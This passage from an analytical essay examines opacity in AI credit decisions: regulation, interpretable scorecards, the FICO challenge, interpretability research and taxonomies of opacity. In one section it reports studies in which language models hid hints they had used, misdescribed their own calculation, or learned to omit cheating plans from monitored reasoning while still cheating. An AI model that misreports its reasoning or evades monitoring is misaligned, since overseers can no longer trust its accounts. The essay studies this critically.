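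In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer credit, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model it uses. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this covers models so complex that the lender can't accurately identify the reasons. The CFPB warned in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. On this view, a lender that can't find out its reasons can't lawfully use the model to refuse people.

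A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, followed in September 2023. Many lenders chose their reasons from a checklist in the bureau's sample forms, and the circular told them not to do so when the listed reasons didn't reflect the real ones. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, so the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. The bureau required this even if applicants would be "surprised, upset, or angered" by the answer, as quoted in HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders' use of A.I*. A lender that refuses people for their brand of phone would have to name the phone, though its rule would still be unintuitive.

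In *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds with Existing Law* (2023), the law firm Covington objected that the second circular conflicted with existing law and that the bureau had issued it without consulting the public. The objection has some basis, because the regulation offers the sample forms as a way to comply and, under the commentary, lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted. Both are hard to reconcile with a demand for much more detail. But a lender that ticks "insufficient income" when income wasn't the reason can hardly claim to have stated its principal reasons.

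Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), says that the bureau will issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". In July 2026, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column by the head of a risk management company (Liput, 2026), described a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same content as the 2022 circular. The number may be a slip for 2022-03, so a lender or applicant would need to see the document before relying on it.

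The withdrawal left the act and the regulation in place, so lenders must still give applicants specific principal reasons. But it removed the bureau's official view of how that duty applies to complex models. Together with the bureau's announcement that it was cutting back enforcement, this removed much of the pressure to comply. State authorities and courts can still adopt the circulars' interpretation of the regulation.

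A later rule change affects what applicants can do with the reasons. On 22 April 2026 the bureau published amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* doesn't list the duty to give reasons among the main changes. But under the new text, a lender no longer breaks this law merely because a neutral criterion has a much worse effect on a protected group. If an applicant learns that her phone counted against her, and can show that the phone rule mostly excludes people of her ethnic group, she would now also have to show that the lender designed or applied the rule to exclude them. The housing law that covers mortgages still allows claims based on effects, and state laws may too.

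### Justification instead of explanation

Some lawyers think that technical explanations are the wrong thing to ask for. Górski argued in August 2026 that the law should demand "justifiable" AI instead of explainable AI. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it to others. A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but she must set out the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to the verdict. She does not have to describe the brain activity that produced it, and Górski thinks that LIME and SHAP offer something like that description.

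In earlier studies he worked on, prospective users who saw the output of such methods were unsure what to make of it, and tax lawyers found it completely unlike the material they normally work with. He thinks a bank that sends applicants such output formally complies with the law but tells them nothing they can use. He wants the bank to give the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them. He interprets the EU's new consumer credit directive, which gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation when automated processing plays any part in a credit assessment, as requiring this. On this reading, a bank that buys its scores from a credit bureau couldn't justify a decision only by citing the bureau, in the same way that a Polish judge can't justify a judgment only by citing an expert.

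This suits applicants who want the bank to justify a refusal. But a convincing justification can have little to do with the decision. The bank in the example could write that a missed payment indicates difficulty in meeting obligations, and that responsible lending rules require it to take this seriously. All of this might be true, yet the bank lends to people with a missed payment as long as they haven't moved. The applicant would spend a year repairing her payment record without learning that her address had mattered.

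The comparison with judges also has a weak point. We accept a judge's written reasons, even if they don't match her actual thinking, partly because they have consequences. An appeal court can overturn the verdict if the reasons are bad, and lawyers will cite them in later, similar cases. A letter explaining a decision by a bank's model doesn't change the model. If the letter says that a missed payment justifies refusal, the model will go on accepting other applicants who have missed one.

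Freiesleben and colleagues don't discuss Górski, but their proposals raise another difficulty for his view. To show that a false record changed her result, or that equally good models give her different results, an applicant needs technical access that a well-argued letter doesn't provide. Górski doesn't reject technical explanations altogether, since he sees them as raw material for the people who write the justification. His view would be stronger if it also required the reasons in the letter to match the model's behaviour. If the bank names the missed payment, someone should rerun the model on other people who missed a payment and check whether it refuses them too.

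The condition matters even more because Górski suggests that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could write the justifications from the case file and the output of the technical methods. He warns that such models make things up, and wants to add logical rules that capture expert knowledge. But a fluent model could write an equally persuasive letter for an acceptance or a refusal.

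### Models that state their reasoning in words

Many language models write out a line of reasoning before they answer, in ordinary sentences with recognisable concepts, so they might seem to avoid the mismatch with human reasoning altogether. If a bank used one to assess applications, it could keep this text as a record of its reasons.

A language model's explanation of its answer comes from a calculation with billions of weights, and may not describe that calculation. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

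Reasoning that a model writes before its answer could differ from an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads its own words as it goes on and can use them as working notes. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested such reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent.

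The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, and it was not especially vague. Training Claude to get more answers right on hard problems at first made it mention hints more often in its reasoning, but the improvement levelled off well before it mentioned most of them.

These were quiz questions, and both models are now old. The hints also made the questions easy, and the models could use the hints without writing anything down. Working notes probably reveal more when a model can't solve the problem without them. But a credit decision may be closer to the quiz, because a model can react instantly to a surname or a postcode and then write three sensible paragraphs about irregular income. Running the same application again under a different name might expose this, even though nobody could find it by reading the paragraphs.

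The companies that build these models also read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported that penalising a model for writing down such plans could teach it to leave them out and keep cheating. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. So a bank can't assume that a newer model will explain its decisions more accurately, and would have to repeat the test with changed names each time it switched models.

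## Whether simpler models or closer study can remove the mismatch

Burrell attributed the mismatch with human reasoning to how people build useful models. If that is right, a bank must choose between an accurate model that it can't properly explain and a less accurate one that it can. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks banks rarely face this choice.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

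Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that operators should use interpretable models for serious decisions, such as those about loans, bail or medical treatment. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. Her main premise is that when the data are a table of meaningful features, such as income and missed payments, simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones.

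She adds that people can't rely on post hoc explanations. A completely faithful explanation of a complex model would have to repeat its whole calculation, so any simpler account must be wrong somewhere. If the account agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and an applicant can't tell whether their own case is one of them.

This doesn't hold for every explanation, because a counterfactual can be exactly true of a model that nobody can follow. But people who use a score often need to know more than a counterfactual tells them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, whose score doesn't depend on how serious the current crime is. A judge who could see the calculation would know to consider the seriousness separately, while one who sees only the score might assume that it's already included.

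The argument therefore depends mostly on accuracy. If a simple model predicts defaults as well as a complex one, a lender has little reason to use the complex one and risk giving misleading explanations. But if the simple model is much less accurate, the lender will refuse more people who would have repaid, and a clear explanation does little to make up for that.

### Scorecards and additive models

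A scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
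|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1 per cent. At 30, he would get 1 point and a risk of 50 per cent. Anyone can check this by hand using the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − total)), where total is the number of points.

A computer program called RiskSLIM chose the table's features and points from data, though the table looks like something a committee might have drawn up. The program can give each candidate feature a whole number of points from −10 to 10. It looks for the combination with the smallest sum of prediction error and a penalty for every feature used. The penalty keeps the table short. The search is hard because whole numbers rule out the tiny adjustments used in ordinary training, but Rudin reports that the program finds the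 best table, or nearly the best, within minutes if there aren't too many features.

Additive models are more flexible. They also add up a separate contribution from each feature, but the contribution can follow a curve or a series of steps:

total = constant + f₁(first feature) + f₂(second feature) + …

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) shows how its model scores an "external risk estimate", a number that is higher for safer borrowers. An estimate of 81 or more contributes −1.094 to the total. Falling below 81 adds 0.768, below 76 another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748, and below 64 another 0.782. A borrower with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds, so the contribution is 1.799. Training cannot make any of the four additions negative, so a worse estimate can never lower the predicted risk.

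Additive models leave out interactions between features. In the bank example from the discussion of post hoc explanations, the risk was 0.05 for someone with neither a missed payment nor a recent move, 0.15 for someone with one of them and 0.55 for someone with both. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the best-fitting additive model gives −0.025, 0.225 and 0.475 for the same three cases. With the cut-off at 0.20, the bank would refuse everyone with just one problem, although their real risk is 0.15. The developer can fix this by adding one term for the pair, which a reader can still follow as a table with four entries. With 23 features there are 253 pairs, so the model stays readable only if few of them matter.

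### The FICO challenge of 2018

Rudin's claim about accuracy was tested publicly on credit data. In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the main American credit score, released about 10,000 anonymous applications for loans secured on homes. Each included 23 features from credit bureau records and showed whether the borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. FICO asked researchers to build accurate models that they could also explain.

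The Duke University team, which included Rudin, sorted the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. A small additive model for each group estimates the risk, and a weighted sum combines the ten estimates. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared this model with more than a dozen others in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They divided the data into ten parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other nine.

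| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, features cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's additive model | – | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees added together) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, eight layers | 67.4% | 72.2% |

The top four figures in the right-hand column differ by less than a percentage point, while a single model's accuracy typically varied by about two points from one test part to another. The test is therefore no evidence that the opaque models were better. Cutting the features into ranges, as with the external risk estimate, raised the two-layer network's accuracy by 4.7 points, more than the 4.1 points separating the best and worst of all the models tested on features cut this way. This supports Rudin's view that careful preparation of the data can matter more than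 a model's complexity.

The low figures for XGBoost on the original features are a little surprising, because a program that builds decision trees should find useful ranges by itself. Someone with a stake in the complex models might have tuned them better. Roughly half of the borrowers fell behind on payments, which is unusual, so the result may not carry over to ordinary applicants.

IBM's entry was simpler still. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes IBM's software for explaining models, reports that the entry had two rules with three conditions each and was 72 per cent accurate, compared with about 74 per cent for the best model of any kind. When the Duke team tested the same method, it was 71.1 per cent accurate. The method therefore made between 200 and 270 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants than the best model, a difference a large lender would notice.

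FICO announced winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. In the main evaluation, data scientists saw the explanations without the model's predictions and made their own. According to IBM, accuracy counted for 70 per cent of the mark and speed for 30 per cent. The task resembled Selbst and Barocas's test of whether a person can simulate a model in her head, so short rules had an obvious advantage.

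Rudin says the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards, and treats this as proof of a "blind belief" that accuracy requires complexity. Her own team, in its entry, described the task more neutrally, as presenting an explainable model. IBM also submitted a model that a person could read in full. The challenge is therefore weaker evidence of that belief than Rudin suggests. It better supports her main claim, because two teams came close to the best accuracy with different kinds of readable model.

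But neither the challenge nor the Duke model removed all opacity. The external risk estimate is a summary of other risk markers, and the published table shows only how much the estimate counts. An applicant whose estimate of 33 raised her predicted risk would have to ask someone else how she got that number.

### Many good models

Rudin explains results like these by pointing out that several models are usually about equally accurate on the same data. The models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best form what she calls a Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

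In the Duke comparison, a lender willing to lose up to one percentage point of accuracy could choose among the additive model, logistic regression, XGBoost and the two-layer network, and so pick one that it can read. To use IBM's two rules, it would have to accept a loss of nearly three points. Whether a good simple model exists therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the operator is willing to lose, and the applicants it would wrongly refuse might choose a different limit.

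Rudin presents this as a theory about why simple models often do well, and it doesn't guarantee that every problem has a good simple model. It is plausible for credit because much of what makes people default, such as illness or job loss, isn't in their credit file. Once a model uses the few strong signals in the file, making it more complex improves its predictions very little. Handwritten digits are different because the image contains nearly everything needed to identify the digit. On the standard collection of digits, a model that only adds up weighted pixels misreads roughly one image in twelve, while good neural networks misread fewer than one in a hundred. Even the simpler model's weighted sum wouldn't work as an explanation, since people don't reason about individual pixels.

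### Newer comparisons, and data that aren't tables

Later research on tabular data has produced mixed results. Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But in January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, clearly beat earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN processes the old cases again whenever it predicts a new one, so there is no fixed formula for the lender's data that someone could inspect. An average over many datasets doesn't show that a particular lender would gain anything from TabPFN, but nobody can now settle whether interpretability reduces accuracy by testing only the methods available in 2018.

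*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models can't solve many interesting real-world problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin would accept an opaque model where no interpretable one performs as well, but she writes that she hasn't yet found a high-stakes problem that needs an opaque model.

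For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of earlier ones. To identify a bird, such a network measures how closely the bird's head resembles the head of a particular clay-coloured sparrow in the training data, does the same for the throat and feathers, and adds up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the calculation, not an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that the networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones. But what counts as similar still depends on a complex network. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compressing an image in a way people barely notice could change which parts the network matched.

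Payments are a harder case for Rudin than loans. A customer's card history might contain thousands of payments, and their order and timing can matter as much as the amounts. An analyst can turn the history into a table with columns such as "payments in the last hour" and then use a scorecard, but this loses any pattern the columns don't capture. In May 2025 the payments company Stripe said that a model trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised its detection of card testing at large businesses from 59 to 97 per cent. (In card testing, thieves try many stolen card numbers to see which still work.) The figure is Stripe's own and compares the model with the company's earlier systems, so it doesn't show how well a readable model would do with the same data, though a gap that large would be hard to close with a scorecard.

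### What a readable model leaves unsolved

People can misread a model even when they can see all of it. *No silver bullet* argues that the reasons someone reads off a simple model can include many details that made no difference to the decision. Suppose a decision tree first asks whether an applicant has recently moved. It refuses those who have for either an unpaid debt or a missed payment, and everyone else only for an unpaid debt. An applicant who has moved and has an unpaid debt would see both facts on her path through the tree and might blame the move, although the debt alone was enough for a refusal.

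The Duke model has a small problem with redundant reasons. For one sample applicant, it lists four main reasons, including that the average age of her accounts is at most 48 months and that it is at most 69 months. The second follows from the first, so she has really received three reasons. Such faults are much easier to repair than those of LIME, because a program can quickly work out exactly which reasons were needed in a decision tree.

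People can also understand a model and still miss its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked thousands of people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those shown a clear model with two features were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its large errors on unusual flats, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

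A simple model can still contain rules that make little sense. The 1970s credit scorecard gave applicants fewer points after two years at an address than after two months. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, Rudin's remedy deals with inscrutable models, and may only make it easier to see that a rule is non-intuitive. That still helps, because people can argue about a strange rule once they know it exists. Amsterdam's Smart Check was an additive model that people could read, but its pilot still produced biased results.

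### Kroll's argument that inscrutability is a choice

Rudin wants people to be able to follow the calculation. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that this is often unnecessary, and that calling a system inscrutable excuses the people who built it. Someone had a purpose for the system and decided it was good enough to use, so that person must have had reasons. Outsiders can ask what the requirements were, which alternatives the developers rejected, and how they tested the system. Outsiders can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs and with what happened to people afterwards.

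Kroll thinks complexity is no excuse, because aircraft are complex too. Aircraft designers start with properties that must always hold, such as the plane responding when the pilot moves a control. They may then fit several motors to the same part of the wing in case one fails, and they have to convince a sceptical expert that the design works. Kroll would call it malpractice to apply machine learning to whatever data is available without working out what the system should achieve. He also thinks that an individual right to explanation distracts from questions about groups, such as whether a lender treats women worse than men, which an explanation given to a single applicant cannot answer.

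This is persuasive for regulators and for the public bodies that buy systems, and it resembles Selbst and Barocas's proposal that developers document their choices. A bank can also use the aircraft designers' method to guarantee some properties, for instance that a higher income never raises an applicant's estimated risk.

But knowing what a system is for and how well it performs doesn't tell an applicant why it refused her. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, show the difference with an example from mathematics. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check 1,834 basic cases. No person could go through all the program's steps, but they knew what it was doing at every point because it checked each case as they would have. A neural network might instead learn from examples which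 maps need only four colours, and never make a mistake. Textbooks would explain how it was trained, but nobody could say how it assessed any particular map.

An applicant who receives a bank's design documents and test results is in a similar position. The documents might show that the model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good borrowers, but she wants to know whether she is one of them.

Testing also finds only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, broadly agrees with Kroll, arguing that scientists can keep meaningful control over important parts of a machine learning system despite its opacity. But he accepts that shortcuts are difficult to anticipate, as when a network sorts medical images by a non-medical mark on them. Rudin mentions a pneumonia-detection network that had picked up on the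 word "portable", which indicates the type of X-ray machine, on the images. Testing such a network at other hospitals can reveal that something is wrong, as Kroll would expect, but someone then has to look more closely to find out what.

Kroll answers that even the inability to explain a single output is a design choice. This is true only if the designers could have built an explainable system that worked well enough, so his argument partly depends on Rudin's. A lender whose model uses 23 named features probably had such an alternative, but for a company that screens billions of payments, the only alternative may have been a system that misses more fraud.

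### Looking inside large networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to explain complex networks as they are, by working out what calculation a trained network has learned. The main obstacle is the one Burrell met in her digit network, where the hidden units didn't correspond to anything with a name. In a large language model, one internal number may contribute to many unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread over many numbers.

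A common approach is to train a second program to rewrite the network's internal numbers as a sum of patterns. If x is the list of internal numbers at some point and d₁, d₂ and so on are the patterns, the program looks for patterns and strengths a₁, a₂ and so on that make

‖x − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

as small as possible. The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the original numbers. The second part is a penalty on the total strength, which leads the program to use only a few patterns at a time.

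Suppose, with invented figures, that two internal numbers are 1.2 and 1.6, and that the program has patterns (1, 0) for money, (0, 1) for rivers and (0.6, 0.8) for banks. It could describe the numbers as 1.2 of money plus 1.6 of rivers, for a total strength of 2.8, or as 2 of banks. Both are exact, and the penalty favours the bank. People add the names afterwards, by looking at the texts in which each pattern is strong. (The field calls these patterns features, although they aren't inputs to the model.)

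To trace one answer, researchers calculate how much each active pattern contributes to later ones, discard the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that described its own method of addition incorrectly. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated patterns connected with Texas, which led to "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas patterns with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram alone, because it confirmed a prediction about how changing the calculation would change the answer.

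The method worked for only part of what the model does. Anthropic used 30 million patterns to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, but said that its diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even these diagrams captured only a fraction of the calculation. In a smaller research model, a version rebuilt from such patterns predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. Working out how a model processed a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. The published examples are mostly successes, so they make the method look more reliable than it is.

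A bank could already get some use from this research. If it found a pattern for foreign surnames that affected credit decisions, it would have good reason to stop and investigate. Not finding one would prove little, since the relevant part of the calculation might be missing from the diagrams. A lender that makes thousands of decisions a day also can't spend hours on each, so it would need to automate the work and be able to trust the automation.

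### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The patterns in these examples were easy to name because people already had words such as "Texas". A network might also use concepts that no person has, and it isn't obvious that we could learn them. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself instead of studying human games.

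When AlphaZero chooses a move, it considers several ways the game could continue. The researchers searched its internal numbers for patterns that were stronger along the continuation it chose than along worse ones. They dropped patterns that also accounted well for human play. They then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each remaining pattern, and kept only the patterns that the weaker version could learn.

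Four of the world's leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the patterns. They next saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for puzzles of the same kinds, without any explanation in words, and then tried a new set. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often on the last set than on the first, though some improved much more than others.

This suggests that the mismatch isn't always permanent, because people may be able to learn a machine's concept from examples even when it has no name. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the type of puzzle. The researchers had also picked out the most teachable patterns in advance. And the players had spent their lives studying chess, whereas a refused borrower can't be expected to train for months to understand one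 decision. The bank's own analysts are more likely to benefit, if they can learn to spot the patterns a fraud detector uses.

### When the operator has a choice

For loans based on credit files, the evidence supports Rudin more than Burrell. A lender that applies an opaque model to twenty or thirty named facts could probably have avoided the mismatch, and SCHUFA's move from more than 250 criteria to twelve suggests that even a large bureau can manage with fewer. Commercial interest may explain the choice of an opaque model better than accuracy does. Rudin notes that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers could read the model, and the Duke team wasn't sure that FICO would want to release a model like theirs.

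Rudin suggests two rules for serious decisions. The stricter rule would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The milder rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable ones are. The milder rule seems a reasonable minimum for credit, since it would show applicants and regulators how much accuracy the lender gains by using a more complex model. But a lender that prefers its opaque model has little reason to work hard on interpretable ones, so it would be better to let outsiders compete on the same data, as FICO did.

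The mismatch is still a real limit when models use photographs, free text or long payment histories. Turning such data into a table can discard much of what makes it useful, and nobody can yet trace most of what a large network does with it. However, operators can choose what they let such a model decide. A bank could let an opaque detector hold a payment and text the customer, but require an employee to find evidence the customer can see and dispute before the bank closes her account.

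## Whether three forms are the right division

Researchers still use Burrell's three forms, sometimes only to single out one of them. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, lists secrecy, technical illiteracy and "cognitive mismatch" but studies only the last, which it describes as distinctive of several powerful kinds of medical model. Other writers have divided opacity differently, often because they were considering different people and problems.

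### Five other classifications

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel (2020) asks what skilled people can fail to know about a computer system, so she leaves out concealment and lack of training. In her terms, functional transparency means knowing which rule the program follows, structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data and hardware. An applicant could know that the invented loan model adds 0.7 for each missed payment without knowing that its code treats a blank income as zero. She could know both and still not know that the program read a damaged file on the day it scored her.

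Florian Boge (2022), writing about neural networks in science, distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns the way training alters a network in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned. Astronomers might be able to follow every adjustment of the weights and still not know which pattern in the data makes the predictions so good. In a footnote in the slides *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Boge says that how-opacity may cover all three of Creel's forms, which would make what-opacity his addition.

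Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, start from what a person wants to understand. Access opacity means she can't inspect or can't follow the parts that determine how the system behaves. Link opacity means she can't learn enough from the model about the thing it models, such as what causes a disease. Semantic opacity means she can't attach any meaning to what the model stores or the steps it takes. They treat Burrell's three forms as causes of access opacity.

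The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021) sorts opacity by what could end it. A disclosure order can end proprietary opacity, and experts can explain a system that is merely complex. Natural opacity occurs in deep learning systems that he thinks nobody can explain in a way people could understand. He is concerned with regulation, which depends on "our ability to understand and evaluate actions" (quoted in Abiri, 2024, *Public Constitutional AI*).

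Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who doesn't know how a decision was made and whether they could find out. Under shallow opacity, the affected person doesn't know but the institution could. Under standard opacity, the experts don't know either. Under deep opacity, the experts couldn't know even with their best efforts.

| Author | Sorts by | Kinds | Place in Burrell's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
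| Burrell | What keeps a person from understanding | Secrecy, technical illiteracy, mismatch | – |
| Creel | Level at which one describes the program | Functional, structural, run | Mostly mismatch |
| Boge | How a network learned, or what it learned | How-opacity, what-opacity | Both inside mismatch |
| Facchini and Termine | What the person wants to understand | Access, link, semantic | Access covers all three forms, semantic is close to mismatch, link has no place |
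| Chesterman | What could end the opacity | Proprietary, complex, natural | Nearly the same three |
| Müller | Who doesn't know, and whether they could | Shallow, standard, deep | Shallow is close to secrecy, standard to mismatch, deep has no place |

These divisions are largely compatible. Creel and Boge subdivide a problem that Burrell treats as one. Chesterman's list differs from Burrell's mainly in claiming that natural opacity is impossible to explain, whereas Burrell holds that even experts struggle with it. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, which suggests that "impossible" is too strong.

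Müller and Burrell do disagree about the affected person. Müller quotes Burrell's remark that people who receive a decision rarely know how it came about, and says it describes only a special case, shallow opacity. This is unfair to Burrell's paper, whose third form of opacity is about experts. Müller's own scheme also loses the important distinction between a bank that keeps its formula secret and one that publishes the whole formula to customers who can't read it. He attributes shallow opacity to a decision by a party in power, which describes only the first bank.

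Facchini and Termine object that Burrell and Creel look only at the inner structure and functioning of a system. This is true of Creel but not of Burrell, since secrecy and technical illiteracy are facts about institutions and people. Their more interesting challenge is link opacity. A model trained on old loans can show that people who have just moved default more often, but not whether staying put would make an applicant more likely to repay. Even a scorecard that anyone can read doesn't answer that question. This gap is serious for a biologist who wants a model to serve as a theory of a disease. But it would be odd to call a credit score opaque because of it, since we don't call a thermometer opaque for failing to show why a room is cold.

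### Müller's deep opacity

Müller claims that some opacity remains "even under ideal conditions and with perfect expert knowledge". He bases this on questions that privacy law raises, such as whether a dataset is anonymous and what someone could derive from it. An analyst can report what a particular method finds in the data today, but not what future methods will find or what combining the data with another dataset will reveal. Researchers have repeatedly identified people in databases that the publishers thought were safe. So nobody can properly tell people what they are consenting to when they hand over their data.

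This is a good argument about ordinary records. The Rotterdam file that reached journalists by accident had no names, but the city couldn't have promised that nobody would ever identify the people in it.

Müller's summary says that the analysts can't know what the system might do, but his reasoning concerns what data might reveal. That reasoning isn't about why a model refused somebody. A refused applicant asks about a calculation that has already happened, with a fixed model and known inputs. Better methods should make that calculation easier to explain, but they make Müller's problem worse because they extract more from the same records.

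Even for data, the claim is too general, and a technique that Müller himself describes shows why. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have missed a payment. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has missed a payment then says "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and someone who hasn't does so with probability ¼. If p is the share of people who have missed a payment, the expected share of "yes" answers is

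¼ + ½p

If 40 per cent say "yes", the estimate for p is 30 per cent, so the survey is useful. But a single "yes" can only multiply the odds that this person missed a payment by ¾ ÷ ¼ = 3. Odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7, or about 56 per cent. No future method can learn more from her answer, because nobody recorded the coin tosses. The limit doesn't apply to other records about her, and it loosens if she answers again with fresh tosses. Still, an expert can justify a firm statement about methods that don't exist yet. Müller also accepts that avoiding deep opacity is "not impossible" if data scientists stop keeping identifiable data. His claim holds best for records already collected in the ordinary way.

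Humphreys's essential opacity seems to allow that a model's own calculation could be permanently opaque, since it depends on what a person could never know. Zednik takes "never" to mean never in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. On this reading, better tools reduce what is impossible to know, though some systems may stay opaque even to the best tools. Humphreys later argued that neural networks represent things in ways that people can't translate into the terms of their own field. Ratti resists this pessimism but gives an example of how the difficulty can arise. A psychiatrist can choose the thickness of the brain's cortex as a feature and explain why, or developers can let a network build its own features from the raw scans. In the second case, some of the opacity arises because people left the choice of features to the network.

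Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, go further and call virtually all models trained on large datasets opaque in principle. They argue that such a system sets part of its own program without anyone necessarily overseeing it. This shows that nobody knows what the program contains, but not that nobody could find out. Their most convincing example is a system that rewrites its program while running, so that no one can tell afterwards which version made a decision. Keeping a log of the versions would prevent this. Still, an explanation that researchers might find in ten years is no use to an applicant whose deadline is next week.

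### Objections to Burrell's three forms

The three forms can overlap, but this isn't a serious objection to the division as long as they need different remedies. SCHUFA's old credit score was secret, and most customers couldn't have used the weights even if they had received them. Overlap does cause a practical problem, because secrecy hides which other forms are present. In the Dutch SyRI case, secrecy kept the court from checking whether the system was complex.

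A more theoretical objection is that the three forms aren't the same kind of thing. Secrecy is a relation between a person and an institution, illiteracy is a relation between a person and her own skills, and mismatch is a relation between a calculation and human cognition. Müller's scheme is more consistent in this respect. The inconsistency in Burrell's list does little harm when one is looking for a remedy, but without a single principle of division, readers can't check whether the list is complete.

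Some complexity is deliberate. Suppose a lender has a scorecard that works as well as its neural network, but uses the network so that it never has to explain a refusal. The lender has the same motive as a secretive firm, but Burrell's scheme would classify this as mismatch, because a court that ordered disclosure of the network's weights still wouldn't understand its decisions. Burrell's forms describe the obstacle but not who created it, so someone has to ask separately whether a readable model would have worked.

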